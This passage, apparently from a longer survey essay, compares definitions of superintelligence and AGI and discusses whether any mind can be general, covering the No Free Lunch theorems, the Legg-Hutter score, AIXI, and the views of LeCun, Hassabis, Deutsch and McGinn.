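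Genewein and colleagues reject this definition for two reasons. It could set the threshold much higher, because people who use AI to extend their abilities might keep making useful contributions long after AI had surpassed them. It is also easy to misunderstand, because even if people could not improve an ASI's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people want. For example, a town might have nothing to add to an ASI's engineering but still have to decide whether it wants a bridge. The second reason seems weaker, since a different name would reduce the misunderstanding.

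### Four difficult cases

Some imaginary systems count as superintelligent under some of the definitions but not others. In the table, the "fast copies" are a million copies of a median worker, each running at 100 times human speed.

| Definition | AlphaFold | Expert level in everything | A million fast copies | Superhuman in all sciences, poor social judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No | Unclear | No |
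| Bostrom, 1998 | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | No | Yes as a speed superintelligence; otherwise unclear | No |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | No | No | Unclear | Possibly |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No, but close | Unclear | No |

AlphaFold fails under every definition because it is narrow, although Morris and colleagues give it the same performance rating as an ASI.

A system at expert level in everything would match a typical specialist in every field, from tax law to cardiology. No person has anything like that breadth. But the definitions compare performance field by field, and the best specialists in each field would still outperform it. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and ASI.

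Such a system might not need much more to cross their threshold. Its owners could run tens of thousands of copies at ten times human speed, which would come close to matching the group of experts in a tenth of the time. The copies would be at a disadvantage mainly on tasks where the humans could rely on one exceptional person. The minimum superintelligence described in *Keep the Future Human* would not have this weakness, because it consists of many AGIs that are each much more capable than the best human expert and run at 100 times human speed.

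The million fast copies would do 100 million worker-years of thinking in a year, over 300 times as much as 30,000 experts do in ten. But they would start without the experts' knowledge or talent, and whether they met the standards of Good or of Genewein and colleagues would depend on how far time and numbers can make up for that. They could translate a library overnight, but might never find a proof that a great mathematician would find. They would also expose a tension between two definitions in Bostrom's book. A median worker has "a human intellect", so a much faster one fits his description of a speed superintelligence, but it might not meet his general definition, which requires outperforming the best minds. Under his 1998 definition, a million separate workers would be more like a company than an intellect.

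The socially inept scientist clearly fails Bostrom's 1998 definition, which includes social skills. The phrase "virtually all domains", which the 2014 definition shares with that of Genewein and colleagues, allows small exceptions, but social judgement is a large one because management, teaching, politics and much of law depend on it. Bostrom's book would name the system after its field, just as it calls an intellect that is superhuman only in engineering an "engineering superintelligence". Morris and colleagues might count it as an ASI, because they require top performance only on most tasks and leave the list of tasks open. The system could invent new drugs or weapons whether or not it counts as a superintelligence.

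### Limits on any superintelligence

Even an ASI that passed all these tests could not do everything. Genewein and colleagues list limits set by physics, the pace of real-world events, the difficulty of manipulating matter, incomplete knowledge, computational complexity and logic.

No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. The energy limit still allows far more computation than the brain is estimated to perform. A computer at room temperature using about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, could in principle erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. In 1998, Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's processing power was 10¹⁷ operations per second. The first figure is tens of thousands of times larger, although an operation is not equivalent to an erased bit.

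The pace of the physical world is a more immediate obstacle. Thinking faster does not make cells divide faster. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a five-year drug trial would feel like a wait of 50,000 years. A simulation can replace an experiment only if it is precise enough, and that precision is difficult to achieve for living organisms, economies and the weather. Measurements are never perfectly accurate, and in some systems small errors grow until prediction becomes impossible. Construction also takes time, energy and materials.

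Other limits are mathematical. For some problems, such as planning the shortest delivery route, the known methods that guarantee the best answer can become impossibly slow as the problem grows. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program, however fast the computer, can correctly determine for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel had shown a few years earlier that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, if a program can list them, leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.

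The mathematical limits apply to whole classes of problems, and often only to the hardest cases. Programmers can prove that some programs will stop, even though no method works for all programs. Stockfish beats every human at chess without calculating perfect play, and a delivery company can save fuel with a route that is very good but not optimal. Some supposed limits on computing are unproven assumptions. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how slow certain searches must be.

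For these reasons, the list does not show whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a human brain or restore the preindustrial climate. Genewein and colleagues write that such feats are not certain even if AI far surpasses people. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, a newsletter post about their work, takes the inclusion of this passage as a hint that they may consider ASI quite capable of these feats. That reads too much into it, since saying that something isn't certain doesn't imply that it is likely or unlikely.

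For ageing, the known limits mostly affect how long the work would take. Even if an ASI designed a treatment quickly, researchers might have to follow patients for decades to confirm that it added thirty years to their lives. Whether such a treatment is possible is a question about biology that neither the speed of light nor Turing's proof helps to answer.

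## Whether any mind can be general across all possible tasks

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and its generality is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covered the exchange.

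Universality is the ability to handle every task in some complete class, such as all the tasks a computer could in principle carry out. Generality is a matter of degree. A dog is more general than a thermostat and a person is more general than a dog, but none of them is universal. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" while accepting that any finite system must specialize to some extent in the kinds of problems it learns from. He also argued that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, but the distinction between generality and universality does not depend on that claim.

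LeCun had objected to the term "AGI" for years. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes a talk in which he said he hated it and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence". He argued that people seem general to themselves because they are unaware of the problems they cannot conceive of.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, made the case more fully and replied to Hassabis. They take "universal" to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and "general", as Hassabis uses it, to mean able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that people can do neither. Even if a brain could in theory carry out any computation, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

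Goldfeder and colleagues consider two common reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can already do many different things, such as making complex plans, moving around and thinking abstractly. They answer that these skills are specialized too, because evolution shaped them for survival. The other reason is that people can specialize in anything from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people are excellent at adapting, but only within the range of tasks that mattered in human evolution. Outside that range, as in chess, even the best human is poor compared with a computer.

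This creates a dilemma for anyone defining AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible and consistent. They argue that a definition covering every computable task is not feasible, because no finite system could meet it, and that one covering only human tasks is inconsistent, because the word "general" would then describe something specialized. They support the first claim mainly with a group of mathematical results.

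### The No Free Lunch theorems

The No Free Lunch theorems show that all methods of learning or search perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. David Wolpert published the theorems for learning in the mid-1990s, most fully in 1996. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved similar results for optimization, the search for the best of many possible solutions.

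A small example shows why the learning version is true. A forager finds red, black and white berries, and each kind is either safe or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labelings. The forager learns whether the red and black berries are safe and has to predict whether the white ones are. One learner, "Same", always predicts that white berries have the same label as black ones, while another, "Opposite", always predicts the other label.

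| Red | Black | White | Which learner is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Same |
| Safe | Safe | Poisonous | Opposite |
| Safe | Poisonous | Safe | Opposite |
| Safe | Poisonous | Poisonous | Same |
| Poisonous | Safe | Safe | Same |
| Poisonous | Safe | Poisonous | Opposite |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Safe | Opposite |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Same |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule could do better. If red berries are safe and black ones are poisonous, only two of the eight labelings fit, and they differ on the white berries, so any prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three combinations of labels for red and black berries, so every learner averages 50%, the same as a coin toss. More data would not help, because with 100 kinds of berries and 99 known labels, two labelings would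 still fit, one for each answer about the last kind.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a similar example in which a learner makes three predictions in each of eight equally likely cases. Every learner gets all three right in one case and all three wrong in another. It makes one mistake in three of the remaining cases and two in the other three. All learners therefore have the same spread of results as well as the same average.

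The optimization version is like a hiker's search for the highest point in thick fog. Walking uphill works well on real hills because neighboring points have similar heights. But in most of the possible ways to assign heights to points, a point's height is unrelated to its neighbors'. Averaged over all possible assignments, walking uphill finds the summit no faster than walking downhill or trying points at random. As Wolpert and Macready put it, better performance on one class of problems is offset by performance on another.

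The No Free Lunch theorems also apply to people. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a scientist who chooses among favorite learning algorithms and then runs the chosen one on all the data. The scientist's whole procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorems apply to it.

The theorems are correct, but they depend on counting all problems equally. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every situation in which a learner does well, there is an inverse situation in which it does badly. The proof treats the two as equally likely, which they rarely are in the real world. If black and white berries in real forests are alike nine times out of ten, "Same" is right 90% of the time and "Opposite" only 10%. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* states that, in general, a learner's performance depends on how closely two lists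 match, one describing the learner and the other giving the real probability of each possible answer to the problem.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well on average across a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling which solution gets which score in any problem from the set always produces another problem in the set. Route planning fails this condition. Shuffling the lengths of all possible delivery routes could give two nearly identical routes very different lengths, which cannot happen on a real map. Igel and Toussaint report that sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition, and that very few of all possible sets do.

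A learner that makes suitable assumptions can therefore outperform others across the problems that the world contains. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for one universal assumption, that simple patterns are more likely than complex ones, although people often cite the No Free Lunch theorems to show that a successful learner needs knowledge of its particular field. They present a classification method that, under conditions they consider reasonable, performs well on all problems with enough structure to allow a shorter description. This is consistent with the theorems because the method would gain nothing on problems without structure.

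Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue, correctly, that no single method works best for every problem. But most definitions of AGI only require a system to match people at a wide range of tasks, and it could do that even if a specialist beat it at each one.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. But a system can learn tasks as it meets them instead of preparing for all of them in advance, and this is the kind of adaptability they favor. What it learns for one task can also help with others, as arithmetic helps with both bookkeeping and carpentry. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that tasks can also interfere with each other when one system learns them together. They expect that an AI trained to fold both proteins and laundry would be worse at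 folding proteins than a specialist, unless it developed specialized parts. A system with many specialized parts can still handle a very wide range of tasks.

### Counting what a brain could compute

In his reply to Hassabis, LeCun supported his view with a calculation about vision. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibers. LeCun treated each fiber as either on or off, so that the eye sends the brain a pattern of a million bits. A visual task, such as detecting a face, is then a function that assigns a yes or no to every possible pattern.

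There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. Since each pattern can have either answer, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. This is the same calculation as for the berries, where three kinds with two possible labels each gave 2³ = 8 labelings.

LeCun then estimated how many of these functions a brain could compute. He assumed that it has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. That comes to 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which can have at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings. Even if every setting computed a different visual function, the brain could compute only a tiny fraction of them, because the exponent of 2 has 16 digits for the brain and 301,030 digits for all possible functions.

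The estimate is rough, but a better one would not change the conclusion. For example, 32 bits may be enough for the strength of a synapse but not for which two of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons it connects, which would take about 73 more. Including them would raise the brain's exponent to about 10¹⁶, which is still tiny by comparison. In an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he used the same argument to conclude that people are "ridiculously specialized". (The transcript gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is actually the number of patterns.)

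By this standard, every possible machine is ridiculously specialized. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could compute at most 2^(10⁸⁰) of the functions, a number whose exponent has only 81 digits. An artificial superintelligence would fall short of universality by nearly as much as a person does. The count therefore cannot show that people are less general than some other mind that could exist.

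Nearly all the functions in the count also have no pattern to learn. A list of a function's answers for every possible input describes it completely, but that list would have 2^1,000,000 entries. A function with a pattern has a much shorter description, such as a program that recognizes faces. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one function in a thousand has one at least eleven bits shorter than the full list.

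To learn one of the others, a person would have to memorize each answer separately, because the answers they already knew would give no clue to the next. Someone who saw ten new images every second for 80 years would see about 25 billion, a negligible fraction of the list. Failing at such a task does not seem to show a lack of intelligence, because there is nothing in the function to understand.

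LeCun suggests in the interview that people may overlook patterns because their brains are not built to perceive them. He compares this to the way people describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. They know almost nothing about the motion of each molecule and call the energy of that motion "heat", but the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that people cannot detect. Such hidden patterns may exist, but they are too rare to support the argument from counting functions. Any pattern that a computer could use would allow a short description of the function, whether or not people could see the pattern, and only a minute fraction of the functions have a short description.

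A thought experiment from the same interview supports LeCun better. In it, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that reconnects the million fibers in a random but fixed order. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual part of the brain connect mostly to their neighbors, and signals from neighboring points in the world would reach neurons that are far apart.

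This task has a pattern, since all the visual information still reaches the brain and describing the new order of the fibers would take only about 18 million bits, about as much as a digital photograph. A brain can store far more than that, so if LeCun is right, the obstacle is its wiring. A learning program that connects every unit to every input would learn scrambled images as easily as normal ones, although it would probably need more examples of normal images than a program designed to detect local patterns. Nobody has performed the operation, and LeCun may underestimate how well a baby's brain could reorganize itself. But the example shows that real evidence of specialization would be a task with a learnable pattern that another system can learn and people cannot.

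### Whether "general" is the wrong word

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that nothing is general, so they can accept that their arguments apply to every machine. They call universal generality "a myth" in practical terms and say AI researchers should stop using the word "general" for their goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that this is only a dispute about words. They answer that words matter when they define the goal of an entire field. In their view, researchers who believe that people are general may define AGI as imitating people, which is much too limited a goal. Those researchers may also misunderstand how to build AGI and look for one method that does everything equally well.

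These warnings are reasonable, but they do not require anyone to give up the word "general", which rarely means "universal" in everyday English. A general hospital cannot treat every illness, and it relies on specialist departments, but it is still more general than an eye clinic. Chollet wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it is one only if generality is all or nothing. LeCun himself seemed to treat generality as a matter of degree in the AI Podcast interview, where he had said that people are "only slightly more general than" when the interviewer interrupted him.

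The stricter meaning also leads Goldfeder and colleagues to reject some definitions unfairly. They classify the definition by Morris and colleagues as "not feasible" because no system with finite resources could achieve it. But that definition requires a wide range of tasks, not all computable ones, and neither the No Free Lunch theorems nor LeCun's count rules that out.

Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the human range of tasks has no special status. A system could be at least as general as a person while covering a different set of tasks, but comparing the two would require deciding how much each task counts.

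### A score over all computable environments

One way to compare them is to include every computable task but count simple ones more. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do this in a formula based on their informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The Legg-Hutter score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments with limited total reward, and the symbols have these meanings:

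- **π** (pi) is the agent. It can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
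- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment in which someone repeatedly tosses two coins. The agent guesses how many will land heads and earns a reward when it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. A more intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. An environment can involve chance, as this one does, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

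The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 next. Both rules fit the evidence, just as two labelings always fit what the forager knows about the berries. The No Free Lunch theorems treat such alternatives as equally likely. Legg and Hutter give the simpler one more weight, so, as they point out, the standard theorems do not apply to their score. They could not have weighted all environments equally anyway, because there are infinitely many.

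Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. Agent A is perfect in the simplest one and poor in the others, while Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and very good in the others.

| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Complexity 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Complexity 10 | 0.00098 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Average with equal weights** | | **0.47** | **0.73** |
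| **Legg-Hutter score** | | **0.26** | **0.16** |

B scores much higher than A if all three environments count equally. A scores higher with Legg and Hutter's weights, because the simplest environment has about 80% of the total weight and counts 256 times as much as the most complex one. B would be the more general agent by a plain count of tasks, since it does well in more environments. The Legg-Hutter score instead favors an agent that does not miss simple patterns.

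Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence would give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is only one environment among many and is complex enough to have little weight. They compare Deep Blue with a basic program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. The program would be hopeless at chess, but it would score higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

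AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far and gives the simpler ones more weight. It works out what every possible course of action would lead to in each one, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in every environment where a general agent can achieve this.

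AIXI is the nearest thing in this theory to a universal mind. Legg and Hutter's work shows that it is possible to describe a mind that is general across all computable tasks, although no physical machine could be one. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, and Legg and Hutter say that predicting future reward accurately would be infeasible even if the complexities were known.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Legg-Hutter definition as infeasible because no finite system could perform well in so many environments. This objection is good against requiring a perfect score but weaker against using the score as a scale. The weights have a finite sum, so a finite, though perhaps enormous, set of environments accounts for 99% of it. Agents can also be compared at any level, as the basic program and Deep Blue show.

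### Problems with the score

The first practical obstacle is that nobody can calculate K(μ) in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept that testers could only estimate the score, by trying an agent on a sample of environments. They suggest replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for how long a program runs.

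José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an earlier test that Legg and Hutter describe, does something similar for letter sequences. In one question, with a complexity of 9, the sequence is a, d, g, j, and the next letter is m. A harder one, with a complexity of 12, is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The next letter is g, because every second letter follows the sequence a, c, e, g. People have taken the test, with what Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable results. But it only measures how well they recognize patterns, not how well they act in an environment that responds to them.

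A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a fixed "reference machine", which serves as the programming language. They argue that the choice of machine makes little difference, because any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program. Changing machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to K. They expect the translation program to be short for reasonable machines.

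However, even a short addition can change the weights a lot. In the example with three environments, suppose that another reference machine needs 4 bits instead of 2 to describe the simplest one and that the other complexities stay the same. Its weight drops from 0.25 to 0.0625. A's score is now about 0.075 and B's is about 0.082, so two extra bits are enough to reverse the ranking. A translation program would normally be much longer than two bits.

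In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that a suitably chosen reference machine can bring the score of any computable agent close to the maximum, however foolish the agent seems. A bad choice can also make AIXI behave very badly, by giving too much weight to environments that discourage exploration. They concluded that the score is subjective. Requiring a "natural" machine would not solve the problem, because there is no agreed way to decide which machines are natural. The score therefore does not provide the neutral scale needed to compare people with AI systems.

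### How general people are under each weighting

If all possible problems count equally, neither people nor anything else is more general than random guessing. In this sense, LeCun is right that people are not general. But the same weighting would make a newborn, a physicist and an ASI equally capable learners, so people cannot mean this when they argue about whether human intelligence is general.

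Under the Legg-Hutter weighting, some agents are more general than others, but nobody knows how well people would score. Legg and Hutter expect people to find and exploit the patterns in extremely simple environments, but are less sure about more complex ones because much of the brain is specialized for processing sensory information. They wonder whether some machine learning algorithms would outscore people.

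That doubt is reasonable because a rule can be simple for a computer and difficult for a person. For example, a very short program can produce a stream of zeros and ones in which each new digit depends on whether the previous 50 contain an odd number of ones, but to most people the stream would look random. Conversely, a person may recognize a friend's face instantly, although a program that did the same would be long. The human brain seems better suited to the patterns of the physical and social world than to patterns that short programs can produce. People might therefore resemble agent B, with a mediocre score despite doing well in many complex environments.

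Humans would score as highly general if each task were weighted by how much it matters to people. Many definitions of AGI rely on this weighting, and it is useful for deciding whether an AI could do human work. But it favors humans, because they chose the tasks and largely chose ones they could do. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a high score on those tasks cannot show that human intelligence is general.

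A fairer list would also include useful tasks that people did not evolve to do and might never have thought of, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. People could be highly general on that list without being universal, or they could have large gaps. Neither the No Free Lunch theorems nor LeCun's count shows which is true, because both mostly cover problems that no mind could learn.

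## Whether a person could learn anything given enough time and memory

Hassabis used the theory of computing to support his claim that a brain could in principle learn anything computable. The Decoder quotes him as calling human brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". The physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that people can understand anything that can be understood.

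### The argument from computing

The argument that every computable task is open to people has four steps:

1. Every computation consists of a few kinds of simple operation, such as reading a symbol, writing one, and following a rule to choose the next operation.
2. A person can perform all of these operations.
3. A person with enough time and paper could therefore carry out any computation.
4. Doing or learning a task that a computer could handle is a computation, so a person could do or learn it too.

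Turing supported the first step in 1936 by analyzing how a person calculates with pencil and paper. He also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine by following a description of it. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory.

Hardly anybody can multiply two 50-digit numbers in their head, but a ten-year-old who knows the times tables can do it on paper using long multiplication, which takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding. The paper stores the intermediate results, so the child only has to think about a few digits at once.

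People are only approximately Turing-complete, because they die, make mistakes and run out of paper. Real computers have limits too. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch described his own computer as a very good approximation to a universal machine. It differs only in that its memory is finite and it will eventually break down.

### The cost in time

Suppose a chess engine performs 10¹¹ elementary operations in the one second it takes to choose a move. A person working through the same program by hand, at one operation per second and without sleeping, would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to choose that move. A game of 40 moves would take over 120,000 years.

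Even this is optimistic. If the engine used a gigabyte of memory, the person would need more than 300,000 pages to write it down, and finding the right page would often take longer than a second. If they made one mistake in every million operations, they would make 100,000 mistakes in a single move.

"In principle" therefore means only that no individual operation is too difficult, which leaves open what anyone can do in a lifetime. The same reasoning applies to very simple machines, so being universal in this sense does not distinguish a person from them. Deutsch told Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, and Pinker replied that it would be a bad choice for playing video games.

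It also doesn't settle the argument about chess. LeCun said that people are terrible at the game because they lack the memory to search through enough moves, which is true whether or not they could play perfectly with unlimited paper. Hassabis's reply was more relevant because it concerned what people have done with the time and memory they actually have. He said it is amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

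Deutsch regards limits on speed and memory as temporary. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argued that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He accepted that some problems would remain out of reach, such as route-planning problems that would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. But no other mind with the same computing power could solve them either.

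### Carrying out a program without understanding it

A system can be Turing-complete without being intelligent. One example is Rule 110, a procedure for coloring rows of squares black or white. Each new square is black if the square directly above it, or the one to the right of that, is black. The exception is when the square above and both its neighbors are black, which makes the new square white. With unlimited space and a suitable first row, this procedure can carry out any computation.

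The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram thinks computationally universal systems are common in nature. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he imagines a spacecraft that visits a planet covered in swirling patterns. His Principle of Computational Equivalence, a hypothesis rather than a theorem, implies that nothing on Earth is computationally more sophisticated than those patterns, and he is willing to call them an "alien intelligence". But if the patterns are as universal as people, universality cannot explain why people can learn law and the patterns cannot.

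A person can also carry out a program without understanding it. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum post quoting Deutsch's work, writes that they could probably calculate the Ackermann function's value A(5, 5) with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. The function grows so fast that A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. Another commenter imagines teaching a kindergartner the rules for manipulating logical symbols. The child could then perform every operation in a calculation about semiconductors without any idea what the operations were for.

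The philosopher John Searle described a similar case, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese follows instructions for writing replies in Chinese. The person still does not understand Chinese, even if something else in the room does. The commenter with the kindergarten example argues that any understanding would have to belong to the whole system of person and paper.

The argument from computing shows that a person could carry out any learning process, but not that the person would learn what it produced. This is a problem for the argument's fourth step. Suppose a person used pen and paper to follow a program for learning Finnish. After many centuries, the paper would contain all the numbers that make up a trained language model. The person could then use them to translate Finnish by following more instructions, but might not have learned a word of it.

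### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. According to *Book Review*, a summary of the book, he counts an explanation as good if it accounts for what people observe and is "hard to vary". The Greek myth of Persephone attributes winter to a goddess's yearly stay in the underworld, but a storyteller could easily substitute another god with another reason for leaving. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because its details are harder to change. It implies, for example, that the northern and southern hemispheres have winter at opposite times of year.

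Deutsch distinguishes being a universal computer from being a universal explainer. A brain must be able to run any program to hold any explanation, but it also needs a program that creates explanations. He thinks people have such a program and that it works by guessing explanations and criticizing them.

Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except for people with serious brain defects. He thought the others were held back by their existing ideas and interests, not their brains. He gave the example of relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected or wanted to speak.

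This answer makes Deutsch's claim hard to test, because he can attribute almost any failure to a lack of interest or background knowledge. But the claim does not require everyone to be equally quick. Even if some people were born with slower brains or poorer memories, they might still be able to understand everything that others can, given more time and notes.

Deutsch's book also offers the "guess" that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and therefore a person. He thinks it would reach this universality in a jump, not by gradually getting better at imitating people. More recently, The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reported his view that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning them into actions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test in which a future model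 solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

### Matters that may be closed to human minds

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this kind of view earlier, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and a person may grasp still more. McGinn cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not.

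McGinn compares closure to the limits of perception, since no species can perceive every property of the world. For example, bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot. The comparison is limited, because people discovered ultraviolet light without being able to see it.

McGinn's main example of a mystery is how the brain produces consciousness. People learn about their experiences by introspection, which doesn't reveal any neurons, and about brains by observing them, for example with scans, which don't show what pain feels like. McGinn concludes that people cannot form the concept that would connect experiences to the brain. He still believes that a natural explanation exists, so a different kind of mind might understand it.

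Deutsch's reply to Rees also applies to McGinn. If people lack only speed or memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no machine could provide, Deutsch says, part of the world has no explanation, which he calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

But an explanation can be natural even if people cannot understand it, just as quantum theory is natural even though chimpanzees cannot understand it. To rule out closure, Deutsch would have to show that human ways of forming concepts are complete, and the universality of computation does not show this. A forum user who defends Deutsch, alanf, asks what could limit understanding other than memory or speed. One possible answer, from another user, is that people may be stuck with inborn structures for language or perception because nobody can wipe a brain and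 reload it.

Deutsch responded to Patel that any special hardware in a brain, whether for love or mathematical insight, is just another computer that exchanges signals with the rest, so an artificial device could do the same job for somebody born without it. The commenter who described the kindergarten child accepts that such additions might eventually let a person understand anything, if they merged seamlessly with the person's own thoughts. But that future person might be unable to explain the new ideas to their earlier self. Deutsch may therefore be right about what people could eventually understand, even if McGinn is right about their present limits.

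Vlerick and Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn shows only that people would find the correct answers hard to grasp, not that they could never arrive at a true theory. Students can calculate distances and prove theorems in a 16-dimensional space, for example, though nobody can picture one. Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking people cannot solve the problem of consciousness conflict with his belief that it has a natural solution. According to Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, the closure thesis fits intellectual history badly, and McGinn himself acknowledges that it is an intuition, not an argument.

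People's failure to solve a problem so far does not show that they never could. Better evidence of a permanent limit on human understanding would be an AI-generated theory that made reliable predictions but that nobody could grasp after decades of good teaching. Even this would not be conclusive, because the theory might be too long or badly explained.

### Building new concepts

A third argument tries to connect computing with understanding more directly. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) claims that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that nearly all people have it. Ruthenis argues that people can imagine and model any mathematical object, and can combine many objects into a new, simpler one. For example, they can treat a series of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market. The new object follows its own rules,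 just as a ball behaves differently from its particles, but people can learn those rules too. If everything in the world has a mathematical description, people can understand any of it. Their limited working memory makes this harder but, on this view, does not make anything permanently impossible for them to understand.

Ruthenis adds that any capable mind would need this ability. The world is too big to fit inside a mind that is part of it, so the mind has to rely on summaries. It cannot know in advance what kinds of concepts those summaries will require, because biology, quantum mechanics and geopolitics have little in common.

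Ruthenis infers from observation that human intelligence is fully general. If human minds were specialized, Ruthenis would expect people to see octopuses doing things that worked well for reasons nobody could ever discover, and to find many other natural processes equally baffling. Instead, people seem able to make sense of whatever they study.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because people choose what to study and, as LeCun suggested, may overlook patterns their brains are not built to perceive. McGinn would also say that people *have* found something they cannot make sense of, namely consciousness.

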